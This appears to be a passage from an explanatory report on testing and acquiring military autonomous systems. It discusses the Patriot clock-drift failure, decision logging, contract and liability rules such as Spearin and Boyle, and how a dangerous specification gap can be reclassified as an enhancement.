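Skeel gives good reason to call this a bug. He points out that rounding 0.1 does not explain the failure by itself, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses a second apart, the error would be about a microsecond, in which a Scud moves less than 2 mm.

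Skeel learned from informants he does not name that when the Army adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, and the errors no longer cancelled. On this account, a reviewer could have found the mistake by searching the program for every place that converted the time.

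The other reading is that Patriot had an unstated limit on its running time. Its designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. GAO describes this as an expectation and quotes no written limit. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, most batteries stayed in fixed positions to protect cities and bases. If Patriot had been restarted every few hours, its range gate would have stayed within a few dozen metres of the right place. The original targets were also slower. Even with the mismatched conversions, the range gate would have taken about 60 hours to shift by 137 m for an aircraft at 1,500 mph, so a conformance test lasting an afternoon would have found nothing wrong.

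If the specification required the software to predict positions to a stated accuracy for as long as it ran, the range gate's drift was a bug. If it required that accuracy only for operations of a few hours, the software may have conformed, and the fault was that nobody had written the limit where a battery commander would see it. The range gate would have stayed on the Scud if the software had kept it from drifting, or if the commander had known the limit and not run the battery long enough for the drift to matter.

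Whether the fault was a bug or a design omission mattered less at the time than the choice of remedy. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to calculate when tracking would fail, although simple proportion gives a 50% shift after 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. They did not say how long was too long, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. The new software had to travel to Dhahran in wartime and arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

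Restarting Patriot reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. An order to restart every eight hours would have been a restriction on use that any battery could follow at once, and it would not have required agreement on the cause. It might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all, but the battery would at least have had a chance to fire.

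### Logs of internal decisions

The Army learned of the drift only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. That fear was reasonable in wartime, so a recorder should be built in and tested beforehand.

The Department of Defense recommends logging an autonomous system's internal decisions as well as its outward behaviour, a practice it calls "cognitive instrumentation". The logs can include sensor readings, the system's picture of its surroundings, and the steps that led to each decision. They help testers distinguish coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors, all of which can look the same from outside.

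Suppose the version of the truck with a neural network hits a mossy rock. The testers could look for the first entry in the log that is wrong:

| What the log contains | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| A camera image blurred by dust | The sensor |
| A clear image, labelled "grass" | The training photographs |
| The label "rock", then a path that passes too close to it | The planning algorithm |
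| A decision to brake, but no command to the brakes | The code that sends the command |

If every log entry is correct and the outcome is still bad, the specification is probably at fault. The log from the ford would contain a lost link, a ten-second wait and a correct braking command, but nothing about water, because no rule mentions water. A similar comparison led the Watchkeeper panel to blame the written requirements instead of the programmers.

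Testers can use a log to identify a suspected cause, but not to prove it. A network may label a mossy rock as grass because its training photographs contained no moss, or because the programmers shrank the images too much before the network received them. The testers could retrain the network with photographs of mossy rocks, or give it larger images, and see which change helps. The department accepts that logging may not make an AI component understandable, and that testers may need other tools to explain its output.

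Logging also uses storage and costs money. A truck that saves a 2 MB image ten times a second produces 72 GB an hour. It could record labels and commands continuously, since they take little space, and save images only from the minute before a sudden stop or a human intervention. But it would then have no images of a mistake that caused neither, such as a wrong turn that nobody noticed until evening. Engineers therefore have to decide what to log before they know which failure they will investigate.

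### Who pays for the repair

Contractors and governments argue over whether a gap is a bug or a design omission because the answer can decide who pays. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor normally repairs a bug at its own expense, since it promised a truck that conforms to the specification. To fix a design omission, the army has to order a change. A standard clause in US government contracts lets the contracting officer do this within the general scope of the work, and the contractor can then claim a fair adjustment to the price and delivery date. Under a contract that reimburses the contractor's costs, the government usually pays for most of the work in either case, so the two sides have less to argue about.

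A warranty extends the contractor's duty to make repairs for a period after acceptance. But a warranty that the truck will conform to its specification does not help an army whose truck stopped in a river while following that specification. The army could ask for a warranty that the truck will complete 95% of its deliveries, but the contractor would charge for risks it cannot control, such as floods and jamming. Without a warranty in force, acceptance usually ends the contractor's duty to make repairs, except in cases of hidden defects that a reasonable inspection would have missed, fraud, or mistakes gross enough to amount to fraud.

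The legal rule on faulty specifications comes from *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a US Supreme Court case about a burst sewer. Spearin, a builder, had agreed to construct a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. A brick sewer ran through the site, and the government's plans specified where to move it and what size and materials to use. He followed them, and the government accepted the work. About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide, and the sewer burst and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer had diverted most of the water into Spearin's. Neither side had known about the dam, which was missing from both the city's plans and the government's.

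Spearin's sewer conformed to its specification but failed because of a false domain assumption, that the connecting sewer was clear. The Court held that by prescribing the sewer's design and location, the government had implicitly guaranteed that a sewer built that way would be adequate. General clauses requiring the builder to visit the site and check the plans did not cancel this guarantee. A federal appeals court still quoted the *Spearin* rule in 2025.

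But the Court also restated the rule that someone who agrees to a fixed price for a job that can be done gets no extra money if the work turns out to be harder than expected. It added that Spearin might have borne the risk of the existing sewers himself if the contract had not included the instructions for moving one.

The army would probably pay for the truck's new link-loss rule, because it wrote "halt and hold after 10 seconds" itself. If it had asked only for a truck that delivers supplies and survives the loss of its radio link, the contractor would have chosen the halt and would have a much weaker claim to be paid for changing it. The more detailed the specification, the more risk moves from the contractor to the government. Many contracts for autonomous systems mix detailed and loose requirements, so the parties may have to trace a bad decision to a particular sentence.

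Arguing over who is responsible for a gap can cost more than repairing it. Restoring Spearin's sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875, although he also wanted the government to deal with the risk of another flood. After 15 months of investigation and correspondence, the Navy cancelled his contract. The government ended up owing him $141,180.86, about $81,000 for unpaid expenses and $60,000 for lost profit.

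### When someone gets hurt

A different rule applies when an injured person, or a dead person's family, sues the contractor. In April 1983, a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and equipment blocked its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000 from Sikorsky, the helicopter's manufacturer.

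The US Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set out when a contractor is safe from such a claim under state law. For a design defect in military equipment, the contractor is not liable if:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the contractor warned the United States about any dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

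The Court reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that state juries should not revise the government's choice through suits against contractors. Contractors would also pass the cost of those suits on to the government through higher prices. The Court required the warning because a contractor with legal protection might otherwise keep quiet about a danger, since revealing it could disrupt the contract and hiding it would bring no liability. The Court did not decide whether Sikorsky met the conditions. It sent the case back because the lower court might have weighed evidence that a jury should have weighed.

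The protection covers features that a government official actually considered. The Court noted that if an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer is not protected. An air conditioner manufacturer would not normally be protected either if the government specified the unit's cooling capacity but not how to build it, because the manufacturer could add a safety feature and still meet the contract.

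A court might sort accidents with the truck as follows:

| Accident | Did the army approve a precise rule? | Did the truck conform? | Contractor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drowns after the truck halts in a river | Yes | Yes | Protected, if it passed on any danger it knew about |
| Truck hits someone because it ignores a 35 cm rock and swerves late | Yes | No | Exposed |
| Truck drives off when the link returns and crushes a soldier | No, nobody considered it | There was no rule to follow | Probably exposed |

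A contractor can be sued over a bug or unspecified behaviour, but an omission in the army's own rule tends to protect the contractor. This gives the contractor a good reason to report surprising behaviour and ask the army to approve or reject it in writing. However, the duty to warn covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so a contractor that never searches for strange behaviour has less to report. The army can correct for this by requiring discovery testing in the contract and asking for the full results.

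Under an older rule that the Court described in *Boyle*, members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries suffered in the course of their service. If the contractor is protected too, an injured soldier and the soldier's family have no one left to sue, although they may receive military benefits.

In April 2026, the US Supreme Court limited this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at a base in Afghanistan had sued the bomber's employer, the contractor Fluor, for supervising the bomber badly. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits … Are Not Preempted* (2026) explains, the Court refused by six votes to three to extend *Boyle* to a contractor accused of going against the government's instructions. The dissenting judges feared that such suits would put military decisions in a war zone before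 the courts. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads the decision as allowing claims over conduct that the government neither required nor authorised. The case concerned services rather than equipment, but if courts apply the same reasoning to software, contractors will find it harder to defend behaviour that no specification mentions.

### Severity and cause

A test manager could reasonably argue that severity alone should decide which problems get repaired first, since a design omission can drown a soldier just as a bug can. Arguing about the cause also takes time. If the army and the contractor disputed the ford for 15 months, as the Navy and Spearin did over the sewer, eight trucks making one trip a day each would get stranded about nine times in total. If a third of those strandings destroyed a $500,000 truck, the delay would cost $1.5 million, perhaps several times the price of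 the new rule.

But engineers can't tell what to repair from severity alone, and ranking each finding separately can hide a pattern. Suppose the truck has stopped once on a railway crossing, twice across a road junction and once in front of a field hospital's gate. Each report might rank low because no harm resulted. Grouping the reports by cause shows that all four stops result from the assumption that a halted truck is safe, which also strands it in rivers. One change to the halt rule could fix all four. The Department of Defense recommends regular reviews of past failures to look for such patterns.

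Identifying the cause also matters for fairness. A contractor should not have to pay for the army's mistakes, but if it never pays for its own, it has little reason to prevent them. People who expect unfair blame also report less. The Global Hawk's high-speed taxi was attributed in one report to a mistaken command and in another to a software glitch. An engineer or planner who expected to be blamed would have had a motive to favour the explanation that put the fault elsewhere.

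The two views conflict less if the team uses severity to decide the order of repairs and any immediate restriction. It can then take a few weeks to establish the cause, and use that to decide who pays and what the programme changes to avoid a repeat. A contract can help by letting the army order an urgent repair, paid for from a reserve fund, with the two sides settling the bill afterwards. The contractor may object that it loses bargaining power once the work is done, so the contract should also name who will settle the dispute and by when.

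### How a serious omission becomes an enhancement

A programme can lose track of a dangerous omission without anyone acting dishonestly. Suppose the tester at the ford files a Category I deficiency report. An engineer finds that the truck obeyed its link-loss rule and writes "works as specified". The truck would need a new capability to avoid stopping in water, so the programme office reclassifies the report as an enhancement called "water-aware halting".

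The change now needs a new requirement and new funding. It goes on a list with a better map display and a quieter engine, and next year's budget pays for the display. The programme reports no open Category I deficiencies, which matches its records. The trucks go into service and, with no open deficiency to see, nobody tells the drivers' commander to avoid fords.

Something similar happened with Watchkeeper. After the first crash, the Ministry of Defence team treated the false touchdown as a capability problem, not a safety problem. When the second crash happened, the change that might have prevented it was still awaiting a decision.

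The enhancement class is useful because users ask for things they want but do not need, and some would call a wish for a faster truck a deficiency if that made the contractor pay for it. A programme can separate the two by asking whether, without the change, the mission could fail or someone could get hurt. If so, the finding is a deficiency, even if the truck fully meets its specification. The programme can then require that a tester and a user both agree before anyone lowers the finding's category, and that any restriction on fording stays in force until the new rule has passed its tests. If there is no money for the change, a named officer has to sign to accept the risk and tell the units that drive the trucks about it.
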